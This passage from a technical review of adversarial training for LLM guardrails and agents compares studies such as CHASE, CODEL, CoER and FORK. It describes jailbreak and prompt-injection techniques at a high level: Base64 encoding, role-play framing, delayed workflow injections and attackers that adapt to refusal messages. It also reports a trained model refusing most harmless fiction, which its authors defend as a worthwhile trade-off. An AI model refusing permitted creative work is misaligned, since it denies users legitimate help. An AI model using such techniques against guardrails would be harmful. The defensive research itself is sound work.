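| Standard probe, usual data | 80% | 98% | 90% | 98% |
| Improved classifier, usual data | 59% | 95% | 81% | 97% |
| Improved classifier, matched data | 17% | 11% | 33% | 96% |

Most of the improvement comes from the data, since the last two rows use the same kind of classifier. Each addition mainly fixed the problem it was designed for. With only the twins added, the probes still flagged 89% of the look-alikes. Adding only the look-alikes instead reduced that to 12%, but the probes still flagged 37% of the twins.

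A guardrail team would therefore probably need look-alikes for every style of attack in its training data. The test look-alikes here had the same formatting as the training ones, so the 11% is weak evidence about harmless text in other styles. The harmless instructions, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop, are a better check because no probe trained on them.

In applications that the probes had not trained on, those trained on the matched data flagged only 58% of plain-text attacks, compared with 95% for the standard probe. Part of the gap comes from the threshold, because the new probes gave lower scores overall but ranked plain-text attacks above their clean twins more reliably (0.85 against 0.78). Kale and Vishwanath report that the same data also helps a filter that reads only text, which is closer to a guardrail than a probe is.

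DARWIN's disguised harmless prompts serve the same purpose, but training on such prompts doesn't fully solve the problem. Some chat models in *Self-Mined Hardness* were also trained on harmless look-alikes and still refused many of them.

### Failures that the generator can't produce

Suppose an attacker model writes good role-plays but never encodes a request. Over several rounds, its success rate against the guardrail falls from 50% to 2%. Encoded requests still get through as often as before, and further rounds won't help because this attacker never adds any to the pool of failures. The falling success rate measures progress only against this attacker, but it can be mistaken for progress towards general robustness.

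Testing on attacks from an unrelated source would reveal the gap. The natural remedy is to train against several attack generators. Developers can check whether the generators really differ by leaving each one out in turn, training on the others and testing on its attacks. If the guardrail does badly on the omitted generator every time, adding a few more similar ones probably won't be enough.

*Semantic Overlays* (2026) trained a defence against prompt injection that changes how the protected model processes its input. The training used a bank of attacks from GCG, which searches for effective strings of characters. The defence learned to block the attacks in the bank but not the next ones that GCG found. The attack success rate fell to 28% at best and then rose again.

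The developers had more success with an attacker that alters the embeddings at the injection's position, which is also much faster than GCG. After that training, a white-box attack (one that uses the model's gradients) failed on most test items. So training against a single attacker can be broad enough if the attacker can search widely and quickly. But a guardrail also has to handle disguises that change a prompt's whole structure.

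Training against a single attack generator can also give some robustness to other attacks. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) reports that chat models trained against GCG gained some robustness to attacks they had not trained on, though those attacks still succeeded up to 50% of the time against Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) found that combining complementary kinds of adversarial training gave broader robustness than any one of them in models that score texts, such as those that rank search results or rate a chatbot's replies. The result may well apply to guardrails, which also turn a text into a score, but the experiments didn't include one.

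### When new failures crowd out old ones

A curriculum built from a guardrail's failures usually drops a case once the guardrail gets it right. Suppose encoded requests fool the guardrail 60% of the time in the first round and 2% after training, so they leave the training pool. The next four rounds train on role-plays. By then the guardrail may miss 30% of encoded requests, but nobody will notice because the program measures only the cases still in the pool.

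Forgetting is the easiest of these problems to detect. The team keeps a fixed test for every old attack and reruns all the tests after each update. To remedy forgetting, the team replays a sample of old cases, including ones the guardrail currently gets right. Sangfor's SESG uses both the tests and the replay.

*AdaptiveGuard* tries to limit forgetting without replay. Researchers at Monash University and the University of Melbourne built it with Transurban, a toll-road company that runs a customer-service chatbot. They began with a small test of Meta's LlamaGuard, using 100 plainly worded harmful requests and three disguised versions of each. LlamaGuard flagged 72% of the plain requests, 50% of those split up by a template, 20% of those wrapped in program code and 12% of those in Base64, a standard way of encoding text.

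The requests are the same in all four conditions, so the disguises must account for the drop. But LlamaGuard may have been unable to read the encoded text, so the drop doesn't show that it had learned known attacks instead of harm. *DecipherGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025), by an overlapping team, put decoders and a translator in front of LlamaGuard, which raised its detection of disguised requests by 18.6 percentage points without retraining. Decoding and translation therefore solve part of the problem, but only for the encodings and languages that these tools cover.

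### Updating on unfamiliar inputs

AdaptiveGuard uses a much smaller classifier, GPT-2 with 137 million parameters, and updates it whenever a prompt looks unlike its training data. To measure this, the program takes the classifier's internal representation of the prompt, f(x), and finds its distance from the average safe prompt and the average unsafe prompt:

$$d(x) = \min_{c \,\in\, \{\text{safe},\, \text{unsafe}\}} \sqrt{(f(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (f(x)-\mu_c)}$$

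Here μ is the average representation of a class and Σ describes how the training prompts vary around those averages. Dividing by this variation gives more weight to deviations in directions where ordinary prompts hardly differ. In the version that worked best, a prompt triggers an update if it is further away than 99% of the training prompts. The trigger caught 95.5% of 1,050 disguised requests from ten attack methods, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were disguised requests.

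However, the trigger detects unusual prompts, which need not be harmful. All the ordinary training prompts were under 100 characters long, and many jailbreak templates are far longer, so length alone may have been enough to distinguish many of the jailbreaks in the test from ordinary prompts. The researchers also trained the classifier on a separate collection of jailbreaks to teach it what unusual prompts look like. They didn't test harmless prompts that were long, encoded or written in program code, which could also trigger updates.

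Each update fine-tunes the classifier with LoRA on one of the detected prompts. The researchers used about 50 prompts from each attack method for updates and kept 50 others for testing. AdaptiveGuard reached its best detection rate after a median of two updates, while LlamaGuard needed four.

Such fast learning is suspicious because two examples can't teach a classifier much about harm in general, but they can teach it to recognise a template. The test prompts used the same disguises on different requests. Every prompt in the updates was harmful, so the classifier could treat the disguise itself as evidence of harm without being corrected. Its detection rate of up to 100% would be expected whether it had learned to recognise harm or only the disguises.

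To measure forgetting, the researchers retested the updated classifier on 954 plain prompts, 640 of them harmful. AdaptiveGuard's F1 stayed at about 85%, changing by no more than 0.4 points during the updates. Updating all the weights instead of using LoRA gave an F1 of 80%, and LlamaGuard-8B's median F1 after the same kind of LoRA updates was also 80%.

If F1 here treats harmful prompts as the class to find, a classifier that flags everything would score

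$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 640}{954 + 640} \approx 80.3\%$$

So the version with all its weights updated may have started flagging almost everything, which would also explain why it caught 100% of the attacks. AdaptiveGuard did better than that, but only by about 5 points. The false positive rate on plain and disguised harmless prompts would be a much better measure of what the updates had done.

The researchers also trained one AdaptiveGuard model on all ten attacks in sequence. It caught 100% of the test prompts for each attack, and they conclude that it remembers earlier attacks. But they describe testing it on each attack after training on that attack, not retesting it on earlier attacks at the end. The 85% therefore shows that the classifier kept most of its performance on plain prompts, but the tests they describe don't measure whether it still catches older disguises.

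### When the test set resembles the training data

Suppose all the harmful prompts in a public collection come from a jailbreak forum and all the harmless ones from office emails. A guardrail could learn to tell forum posts from emails rather than harmful prompts from harmless ones, and it would still do well on the collection's test set. Choosing hard cases from the same collection would not help much, because the source would still predict the label for most of them.

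Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much difference this makes. He combined 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, including plain harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections. Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones. He trained probes on four chat models and tested them in the usual way, then tested them on each dataset after training only on the others.

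| Chat model | Usual test | Each dataset left out in turn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Each score is the chance that a malicious prompt ranks above a harmless one. For Llama, the chance of ranking a pair in the wrong order rises from 0.4% to 8.8%. A separate classifier correctly identified a prompt's source dataset 96.6% of the time, so the information needed for this shortcut was easily available.

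Single-source datasets don't fully explain the drops in accuracy. A dataset with equal numbers of malicious and harmless prompts had one of the largest drops, from 94.5% to 69.1%, though the two figures come from different samples of the dataset.

Fomin tried seven standard remedies, such as giving small datasets more weight or training the model to remove information about a prompt's source from its representation. They changed accuracy by between -1.75 and +0.7 percentage points, and none closed the gap. He didn't try weighting prompts by failure rate, so the experiment doesn't show whether such a curriculum would widen or narrow the gap.

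Leaving whole datasets out of training reveals this problem without requiring new prompts. However, these datasets are public, so the developers of a finished guardrail may have trained on them. Private tests avoid that if people who had no part in the training write the prompts and nobody uses the scores to choose training data or versions. For example, a team that picks the best of 50 versions by their private test scores has started to fit the guardrail to that test.

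### The November 2025 study of ten guardrails

Young used a private test of this kind. He gave ten public guardrails 1,300 prompts from public sources and 145 new ones. Most of the new prompts placed a harmful aim in a professional setting such as research or business. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate on the public prompts, fell from 91.0% on those to 33.8% on the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell by only 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%, and Young concludes that it generalises best.

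The headline comparison uses new prompts but also changes the share that are harmless, from about 38% in the public set to only 7% in the new one. A guardrail that passed every prompt would therefore score 32 points lower on the new set, despite having learned nothing about either set.

The last two columns of the table use Young's other figures to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. Qwen3Guard classified 49 of the 145 new prompts correctly. Only 10 of the 145 were harmless, so it caught between 39 and 49 of the 135 harmful ones. Subtracting that range from the total number of harmful prompts it caught gives the range for the public set.

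| Guardrail | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful caught, public | Harmful caught, new |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

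The drop is real for the three strongest guardrails, which caught most of the harmful public prompts but at most half of the new ones. LlamaGuard-3-8B caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets, so its apparent drop of 26 points comes almost entirely from the change in the mix of prompts.

Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's small drop isn't much of a recommendation either, since the model caught only about half of the harmful prompts in each set. In 11.1% of its responses, it wrote a substantive answer to the prompt instead of judging whether the prompt was harmful, which Young calls "helpful mode". A guardrail can have a small drop because it is equally weak on both sets, so its score on new attacks matters more than the size of the drop.

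### What the study can't separate

The new set is small, with only 10 prompts in some categories and an overall margin of error of about 8 percentage points. It is large enough to show that Qwen3Guard's score fell, but not to rank guardrails with similar scores.

The new prompts also hide their aim behind a plausible reason, while Young describes the public ones as openly harmful. In one example, the writer claims to work for a vendor and asks about the process for accessing a database. A real vendor might ask the same thing, and a guardrail whose policy covers weapons and violence may not be meant to stop it. Annotators agreed closely on the labels, but the new prompts may still be harder than the public ones, or partly outside some guardrails' policies. Business-framed attacks fooled or confused the guardrails 96.8% of the time.

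Young acknowledges that he can't prove contamination, meaning that the public test prompts were in the guardrails' training data. A guardrail could also have learned the style of public jailbreaks without training on those exact prompts, or the new prompts could be harder. Writing another set of prompts in the old public style would help distinguish these explanations. If Qwen3Guard still caught about 90% of them, it would not have been relying on memorised wording, and the new prompts' style or difficulty would more likely explain its failures on them. If it also failed on the set in the old style, contamination would be more likely.

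The study also didn't vary the training curriculum. It tested ten finished guardrails from different developers, with different data, sizes and policies. The results are a good reason to use private tests, but they can't show whether training on failures makes a guardrail generalise worse. To find out, a team would have to train two copies of the same guardrail on examples from the same pool, one on the examples it failed and the other on a random sample of equal size, and compare them on the private prompts.

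### Robust overfitting

Adversarial training can also go wrong when the type of attack stays the same. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020), Rice, Wong and Kolter trained image classifiers on altered pictures using the min-max method from Mądry and colleagues. After a certain point, further training made the classifiers better at resisting attacks on the training pictures but worse at resisting the same attacks on new pictures. The researchers called this robust overfitting.

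The table gives the share of attacked test pictures that the classifiers got wrong. The attacker could change each pixel by a small fixed amount.

| Dataset | Best point in training | End of training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 (more categories) | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 62.7% | 85.5% |

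This was surprising because ordinary image classifiers usually keep improving on new pictures, or at least don't get much worse, when training continues for a long time. On CIFAR-10, performance peaked shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, which came at 100 passes through the data. Smoother learning-rate schedules and different network sizes didn't prevent the effect.

Stopping training early was the best simple remedy. The original method, stopped at its best point, had an error of 43.2%, about the same as the 43.4% reported for TRADES, a newer method that had seemed a large advance. Rice and colleagues also tried other remedies alone, such as penalising large weights or altering the training pictures, but these generally did no better than early stopping.

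*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) notes that the effect is stronger when the attacker can make larger changes, and that label noise is one proposed explanation. If that explanation is right, it is another reason to worry about label errors among hard cases.

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue for general-purpose AI, lists robust overfitting among the risks of adversarial training. But there seems to be no published test of this in a language guardrail. The rise in attack success in *Semantic Overlays* looks similar, but GCG found new attacks in each round, so the defence may just have been too narrow. SESG's loss on mathematical obfuscation after reinforcement learning isn't a clear case either, because that was a new attack family, whereas Rice and colleagues kept the attack method fixed.

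The effect may be weaker in guardrails because many of them train for only a few passes over their data. DARWIN makes about 320 updates and generates new attacks in every round, while the image classifiers went through the same pictures more than 150 times. A guardrail trained many times on the same small pool of hard cases would be closer to the image experiments.

A team could test for robust overfitting directly by saving the guardrail at regular points in training and measuring each version on the training attacks and on new requests that the same attacker has disguised. If the guardrail is overfitting, its error at a fixed false positive rate would fall on the training attacks and rise on the new requests. To use early stopping as a remedy, the team would need a third set of attacks for choosing the stopping point, because choosing it on the final test would make the chosen version look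 better than it is.

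## Do defences trained this way stop attacks kept out of training?

Most defences trained this way stop more new attacks than they did before training, but how much they improve depends heavily on the attacker. After training, 0.2% of attacks on one agent succeeded when they came from the attacker it had trained against, compared with 14.1% when they came from an unrelated attacker.

Six studies bear on this question, but only *Peer Pressure* (2026), which is mainly about insecure computer code, trained a guardrail classifier. *CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) trained a chat model. *CODEL* (Yang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) and *CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to ignore prompt injections. Man and colleagues (2026) and *RvB* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) revised a guardrail's written rules without changing any model weights.

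| System | What training changed | Main test | What was new in the test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CHASE, from Markasserithodi and colleagues | Chat model | Five published attack methods | The methods, some of which adapt to the model |
| CODEL, from Yang and colleagues | Agent | Two suites of prompt injections | Attacks adapted to each defence, in familiar tasks |
| CoER, from Zhang and colleagues | Agent | The attacker from its own training | The tasks |
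| FORK, from Man and colleagues | Guardrail's written rules | An attacker that reads every refusal | The tasks and the attacker, which adapts |
| RvB, from Huang and colleagues | Guardrail's written rules | The training attacker's latest attacks | Attacks adapted to the current rules |
| The guardrail in *Peer Pressure* | Classifier | The attacker from its own training | The attacker's latest prompts |

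### New attack methods against a chat model

CHASE starts with an attacker, a 14-billion-parameter model called Hermes 4, that receives no examples of jailbreaks. Its instructions only ask it to rewrite a harmful request and keep the intent. Reinforcement learning then gives each rewrite the reward

$$R = S \times I$$

where S measures how fully the target model complied (0 if it refused) and I measures how well the reply serves the original request. Both run from 0 to 1. Multiplying them discourages the attacker from weakening the request. A weakened request might score 0.9 for compliance and 0.1 for intent, while a half-successful attack with the real request might score 0.5 for each. Adding the scores would give both attacks 1.0, but the products are 0.09 and 0.25.

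Markasserithodi and colleagues trained this attacker against Llama 3.1 8B and collected about 800 successful rewrites. They then trained the same model to refuse them. Reinforcement learning alone got it to refuse only 48%, because at first the model complied almost every time and it learned little from most groups of sampled answers. So they sampled more answers, kept the best refusals and fine-tuned the model on those, along with answers to harmless requests.

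The test applied five published attack methods to 200 harmful requests, 100 each from the collections BeaverTails and JailbreakBench. Each reply gets the score

$$\frac{(1-r)(c+s-2)}{8}$$

where r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and c and s rate from 1 to 5 how convincing and how specific the reply is. A refusal scores 0 and a detailed harmful answer scores 1.

As a control, the researchers repeated the defender's training with prompts from PAIR instead of their own attacker's rewrites. The table shows the published scores averaged over the two collections.

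| Attack | Before training | Trained on PAIR | Trained on CHASE's attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PAIR (revises a prompt after each reply) | 0.667 | 0.138 | 0.508 |
| TAP (searches a tree of revisions) | 0.538 | 0.478 | 0.270 |
| AutoDAN (mutates and recombines prompts) | 0.564 | 0.457 | 0.216 |
| PAP (uses persuasion) | 0.559 | 0.535 | 0.270 |
| Translation into rarely used languages | 0.066 | 0.103 | 0.097 |
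| Average without PAIR | 0.432 | 0.393 | 0.213 |

The headline comparison, a 43% reduction for CHASE against 29% for the control, includes PAIR, the attack method the control was trained on. On the four methods new to both defenders, training on PAIR lowered the average score by 9%, while training on CHASE's attacks lowered it by 51%. This is good evidence that training on a single attack method can carry over poorly to others.

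In the first round, the attacker trained only against the original chat model, and the defender then trained once on the attacks it found, so that result isn't evidence that the two need to adapt to each other. In two further rounds, each side trained against the other's latest version, and the average over all five attacks fell from 0.272 to 0.162 and then 0.115. But the paper doesn't include a defender trained for longer on the first round's attacks, which might also have improved.

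Attack methods kept out of training may also belong to the same families as those used in it. CHASE's attacker came to favour fiction and role-play, which many published jailbreaks also use. Translation is the clearest new family in the test, and training didn't help against it, although few translation attacks worked even before training. Some of the test requests may also have been used in training, because one appendix lists JailbreakBench, which has only 100 harmful requests, among the sources of the attacker's training requests.

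PAIR remained a problem because it revises its prompts in response to refusals. On JailbreakBench, the model refused 11% of the time under PAIR both before and after training. The model's score improved only because its harmful answers became less convincing or less specific.

### The price in harmless fiction

The trained model answered only 44.4% of the harmless prompts in XSTest. The share varied widely with the kind of prompt:

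| Harmless prompts about | Answered |
| --- | --- |
| Privacy of public figures | 96% |
| Definitions | 76% |
| Historical events | 68% |
| Figurative language | 24% |
| Privacy of fictional characters | 16% |
| Games and stories | 8% |

Markasserithodi and colleagues accept that the model reacts to the framing of a request instead of the user's intent, and argue that refusing fiction is a worthwhile trade-off because so many jailbreaks use it. That may be true for some operators. But a model that refuses most fiction will stop any attack method that relies on fiction, so the 51% reduction could come largely from learning to refuse that style. The paper doesn't give XSTest results for the version trained on PAIR, which would show whether CHASE still does better at the same rate of over-blocking.

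The paper reports no false refusals on 100 everyday prompts from Alpaca, the dataset that also supplied the harmless training examples. The model's score on a general conversation test fell from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10.

### Agents against attackers that adapt

To test existing defences, Yang and colleagues first rewrote by hand 48 prompt injections from AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. They kept the attacker's goal, the place of the injection and the target tool the same, but presented the harmful step as part of a plausible workflow, so that the agent went wrong several steps later instead of at once.

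TS-Guard, a guardrail that checks each action before the agent takes it, let through 4 of the original attacks and 26 of the rewritten ones. The number that got through rose from 7 to 16 for PIGuard, a guardrail that looks for injections in text, and from 3 to 10 for the Meta-SecAlign model.

CODEL trains an agent against delayed attacks like these. In each round, a program searches injection points, methods and wordings for attacks that still work, and favours those that take effect late. The agent then trains on these attacks by reinforcement learning. It gets separate rewards for resisting the attack and for continuing the user's task, so it can't earn full reward by abandoning the task.

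After ten rounds, Yang and colleagues tested the agent on AutoDojo and ASPI, two suites that adjust their attacks to the defence they face.

| Defence | AutoDojo, attack success | ASPI, attack success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PIGuard | about 42% | 29.86% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 18.9% | 17.45% |
| CODEL | 8.1% | 12.4% |

These attacks are the hardest kind of "unseen", but both suites reuse AgentDojo's tasks, which CODEL had trained on. Meta-SecAlign also differs from CODEL in its data and training method, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the changing attacker. Neither suite's attacks seem very strong, since the strongest attacks in *SecPO* nearly always beat Meta-SecAlign. CODEL's figures would probably rise against attacks of similar strength.

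A third test, LatentDojo, uses attacks that CODEL's own search program found while the agent's weights stayed fixed. The agent hadn't trained on those attacks, but it had trained on others from the same source, so the test is only partly independent of its training.

CoER allows a more revealing comparison because Zhang and colleagues used both a familiar attacker and an unrelated one. Their agent, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, first trained together with an attacker that could inject text several times during a task and adjust to what the agent did. Two stronger models then carried out training tasks while attackers saved from that run tried to mislead them. The agent learned to copy 5,760 demonstrations in which a stronger model finished the task and the attacker failed.

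The familiar attacker in the table comes from the same training run. The unrelated one, GPT-5.4, runs the attacks in a benchmark called AgentLAB.

| Stage | Familiar attacker, attack success | Unrelated attacker, attack success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 41.3% | 37.4% |
| After training with the attacker | 25.8% | 15.8% |
| After copying demonstrations | 0.2% | 14.1% |

Copying the demonstrations almost eliminated successful attacks by the familiar attacker but made little difference against GPT-5.4, where the drop from 15.8% to 14.1% could be chance. The demonstrations likely helped less against GPT-5.4 because they showed how to handle attackers closely related to the one in the main test. The stage did help elsewhere, raising the share of AgentLAB tasks that the agent finished safely from 70.4% to 77.1% and cutting the success rate of fixed injections in another benchmark,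 AgentDyn, from 17.1% to 2.5%.

Training with the attacker looks better on the unrelated test, where it accounts for nearly all of the improvement. However, the published AgentLAB results don't include an agent trained on fixed attacks, and such an agent might have improved as much.

Zhang and colleagues also froze the finished agent's weights and continued to train an attacker against it. The attacker's success rate never rose above 0.59%. This attacker started from a saved version that had been trained alongside the same agent, so the result is less impressive than it would be with a new attacker. When four saved attackers each had two attempts at every case, at least one attempt succeeded in 5.0% of cases.

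None of this came from refusing to work. The agent finished 80.5% of tasks when nobody attacked it, compared with 77.9% before training.

### Rules that improve without training

In FORK, a language model reads a set of written rules and decides whether an agent's next action may go ahead. If it blocks the action, it writes a message explaining the problem. The message helps an honest agent recover, but an attacker can also read it and try something else. Man and colleagues therefore revised the rules against an attacker that received every message.

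The test of FORK used a different attacker model, new tasks and up to five attempts at each. Averaged over three agents, attack success fell from 78.4% without a guardrail to 14.1% with FORK, while the best rival guardrail lowered it to 55.0%. With FORK, the agents' completion rate on harmless tasks fell by only 0.5 points.

A weaker guardrail model, which they also used for their controls, makes it easier to find the source of the reduction.

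| Guardrail | Attack success | Harmless tasks completed under attack | Harmless tasks completed without attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 95.0% | 73.8% | 81.8% |
| Untrained rules, fixed refusal message | 30.3% | 58.6% | 70.9% |
| Untrained rules, explanations | 39.3% | 60.1% | 71.5% |
| FORK | 31.1% | 68.4% | 77.9% |

The untrained guardrail with a fixed message stopped as many attacks as FORK. It was instructed to allow only what the user or operator had authorised, and it had a copy of the user's original request that the attacker couldn't alter. Training the rules against an attacker recovered most of the harmless tasks that the untrained guardrail had blocked or derailed. When guardrails are compared at equal attack success, this is a real improvement, but the gain is in less over-blocking.

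FORK's results also show that a fixed test can reveal little about an agent's vulnerability to adaptive attacks. Against an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 without a guardrail, 0.1% of AgentDojo's fixed injections succeeded, compared with 66.3% of the adaptive attacks. Part of that gap exists because the adaptive attacker could also rewrite the user's message before it reached the agent.

RvB improves a jailbreak guardrail in a similar way. GPT-4o-mini checks each prompt against written rules. After each round, it adds broader rules based on what the successful jailbreaks have in common. Huang and colleagues estimate that all four rounds together cost about $11.

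The attacker could make up to 30 attempts at each harmful request. In the early rounds it succeeded on every request, taking 1.5 attempts on average. In the last round, against the final guardrail, it still succeeded on 55% of requests, but those successes took an average of 11.1 attempts.

Huang and colleagues also report that the rules carry over to four outside collections. On JailbreakBench, however, the first version of the guardrail already stopped 96% of the prompts, which left little room for improvement, and the last version stopped 99%. False alarms stayed near zero on harmless prompts that another model wrote to check the new rules, but harmless prompts from an unrelated source would be a harder test.

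All of these attackers had limited attempts and computing power. More capable attackers exist. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported an automated method that got past the strongest deployed classifiers.

### How much a changing attacker adds

Training on fixed attacks also helps, so comparing a defence before and after training can't show whether the attacker needed to change. Three of the studies include a version trained on fixed attacks or against an attacker that didn't learn between rounds. The CoER figures are from before the demonstrations. Harmless tasks are those completed with no attacker present, and figures are comparable only within a row.

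| System | Attack success, fixed | Attack success, changing | Harmless tasks, fixed | Harmless tasks, changing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CODEL | 9.7% | 4.2% | 70.4% | 77.9% |
| CoER | 31.0% | 25.8% | 75.6% | 79.2% |
| FORK | 35.8% | 31.1% | 74.0% | 77.9% |

Training against the changing attacker gave better results on both measures in every row, so the lower attack success didn't come from over-blocking. The gains are about five points each, much smaller than the headline reductions.

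It is also hard to generalise from these results to new attackers. CODEL's row shows results against AgentDojo's own attacks, and CoER's shows results against the attacker used in its training run. Only FORK's row involves an unrelated attacker that adapts. Man and colleagues trained each version once, and Zhang and colleagues repeated the tests three times but not the training, so some of the differences may not recur if the models were retrained.

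In CODEL's training record, the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks fell from 40.4% to 4.5% in three rounds and eventually to zero, so the agent had almost nothing left to learn from them in later rounds. Yet 9.7% of the attacks in the final test still succeeded against the agent trained this way. When Yang and colleagues instead froze the agent and let the attacker continue training, the attacker's success rate rose from 27.3% to 66.2%. The attacker was therefore learning, and its success rate in the full system didn't fall just because it had stopped finding attacks.

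*Peer Pressure* comes closest to testing this question for a guardrail classifier. The final attacker got 9.3% of its attempts past the guardrail that had trained with it and 18.6% past a guardrail that had trained against a frozen early version of the attacker. During training, the attacker's success rate against WildGuard, which was not involved in the training, rose from 12.4% to 27.8%.

Halving attack success is a large effect, but the result has the same weakness as CoER's main test. Only the better guardrail had already trained on this attacker's recent prompts. The attacker had also trained to beat that guardrail, which biases the comparison the other way. An unrelated attacker would give a fairer comparison. DARWIN's test on excluded attack families avoids this problem, though its attacks didn't adapt. SESG improved on threats it had not yet trained on, but that test had no fixed-attack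 control.

### Keeping old opponents

To limit forgetting, CoER and FORK both save old versions of each side and bring them back during training.

In CoER, 40% of the attacked training tasks pair the current attacker with the current agent, 25% pair a saved attacker with the current agent, 25% pair the current attacker with a saved agent, and the rest use fixed injections. Without saved opponents, attack success was 28.1% instead of 25.8%, and the agent safely finished 52.9% of attacked tasks instead of 54.8%. In a separate comparison, the agent safely finished 51.7% of tasks when neither side trained against saved opponents, between 52.2% and 52.7% when one side did, and 54.1% when both did. Results were better with saved opponents in both comparisons, but the differences were small and each version was trained only once.

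FORK chooses its opponents with a cross-play table. Suppose there are two saved attackers and two saved guardrails, with these invented rates of attack success:

| | Guardrail 1 | Guardrail 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacker 1 | 10% | 40% |
| Attacker 2 | 50% | 20% |

The next guardrail trains against both attackers equally often, even though Attacker 2 has the higher average. Guardrail 2 already handles Attacker 2 fairly well and is weak against Attacker 1. The program picks the mixture of attackers with the highest success rate against whichever guardrail resists it most. If Attacker 1 appears a fraction x of the time, attack success is 50 − 40x percent against Guardrail 1 and 20 + 20x percent against Guardrail 2. The lower of the two is highest at x = 0.5, where both are 30%. FORK also gives every saved version a small extra chance of selection.

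When Man and colleagues used only the latest opponent instead, attack success in the main test rose from 31.1% to 36.2%, and the number of harmless tasks completed changed little. This increase is about as large as the effect of letting the attacker learn at all.

FORK's cross-play table helps explain why old attackers stay useful. Different saved attackers were strongest against different guardrails, so no single attacker covered every weakness. Most of the progress came early. Averaged over all saved attackers, attack success fell from 51.0% to 36.5% with the first revision of the rules and to 32.7% with the second. But these figures come from the same 65 pairs of tasks that FORK trained on, so they can't show how the guardrail handles new tasks.

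RvB's cross-play results also show no forgetting, at least for one attacker. Later versions of its rules stopped more of both the old and the new attacks.

### Did harder cases help, or just newer ones?

Using a changing attacker and ordering attacks by failure rate are separate treatments, so a team could do either without the other. The attacker affects which attacks exist, and the ordering affects when the model trains on them.

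None of the six studies isolates the effect of failure rates. CHASE trains its defender on attacks that succeeded, but doesn't compare this with training on a random sample of all the attacker's attempts. RvB likewise revises its rules using only successful attacks. CoER is more likely to pick saved opponents that earned high rewards, but has no version that picks saved opponents at random.

CODEL comes closer, because its search program scores each branch of possible attacks by

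$$\frac{\text{successes}}{\text{attempts}} \times \text{lateness} \;+\; C\sqrt{\frac{\ln(\text{attempts on parent branch})}{\text{attempts}}}$$

The first fraction is the agent's failure rate on that branch. Lateness, between 0 and 1, measures how long successful attacks took to show an effect. The last term, with a constant C, favours branches that the program has rarely tried. The counts carry over from round to round while the agent keeps changing, so the failure rate is partly out of date.

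Replacing this search with fixed attacks raised attack success from 4.2% to 9.7%, but it removed both the new attacks and the use of failure rates, so their effects can't be separated. Yang and colleagues tested lateness separately. Attack success was 7.0% when the search ignored how late the agent failed, and 7.6% when the agent's training no longer gave extra weight to late-acting attacks. That weighting depended on how late the agent failed, not how often.

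FORK also selects by measured success rates, but it chooses attackers instead of individual cases. Removing this selection made the guardrail worse, but the control used only the newest attacker, so picking saved attackers at random might have worked just as well.
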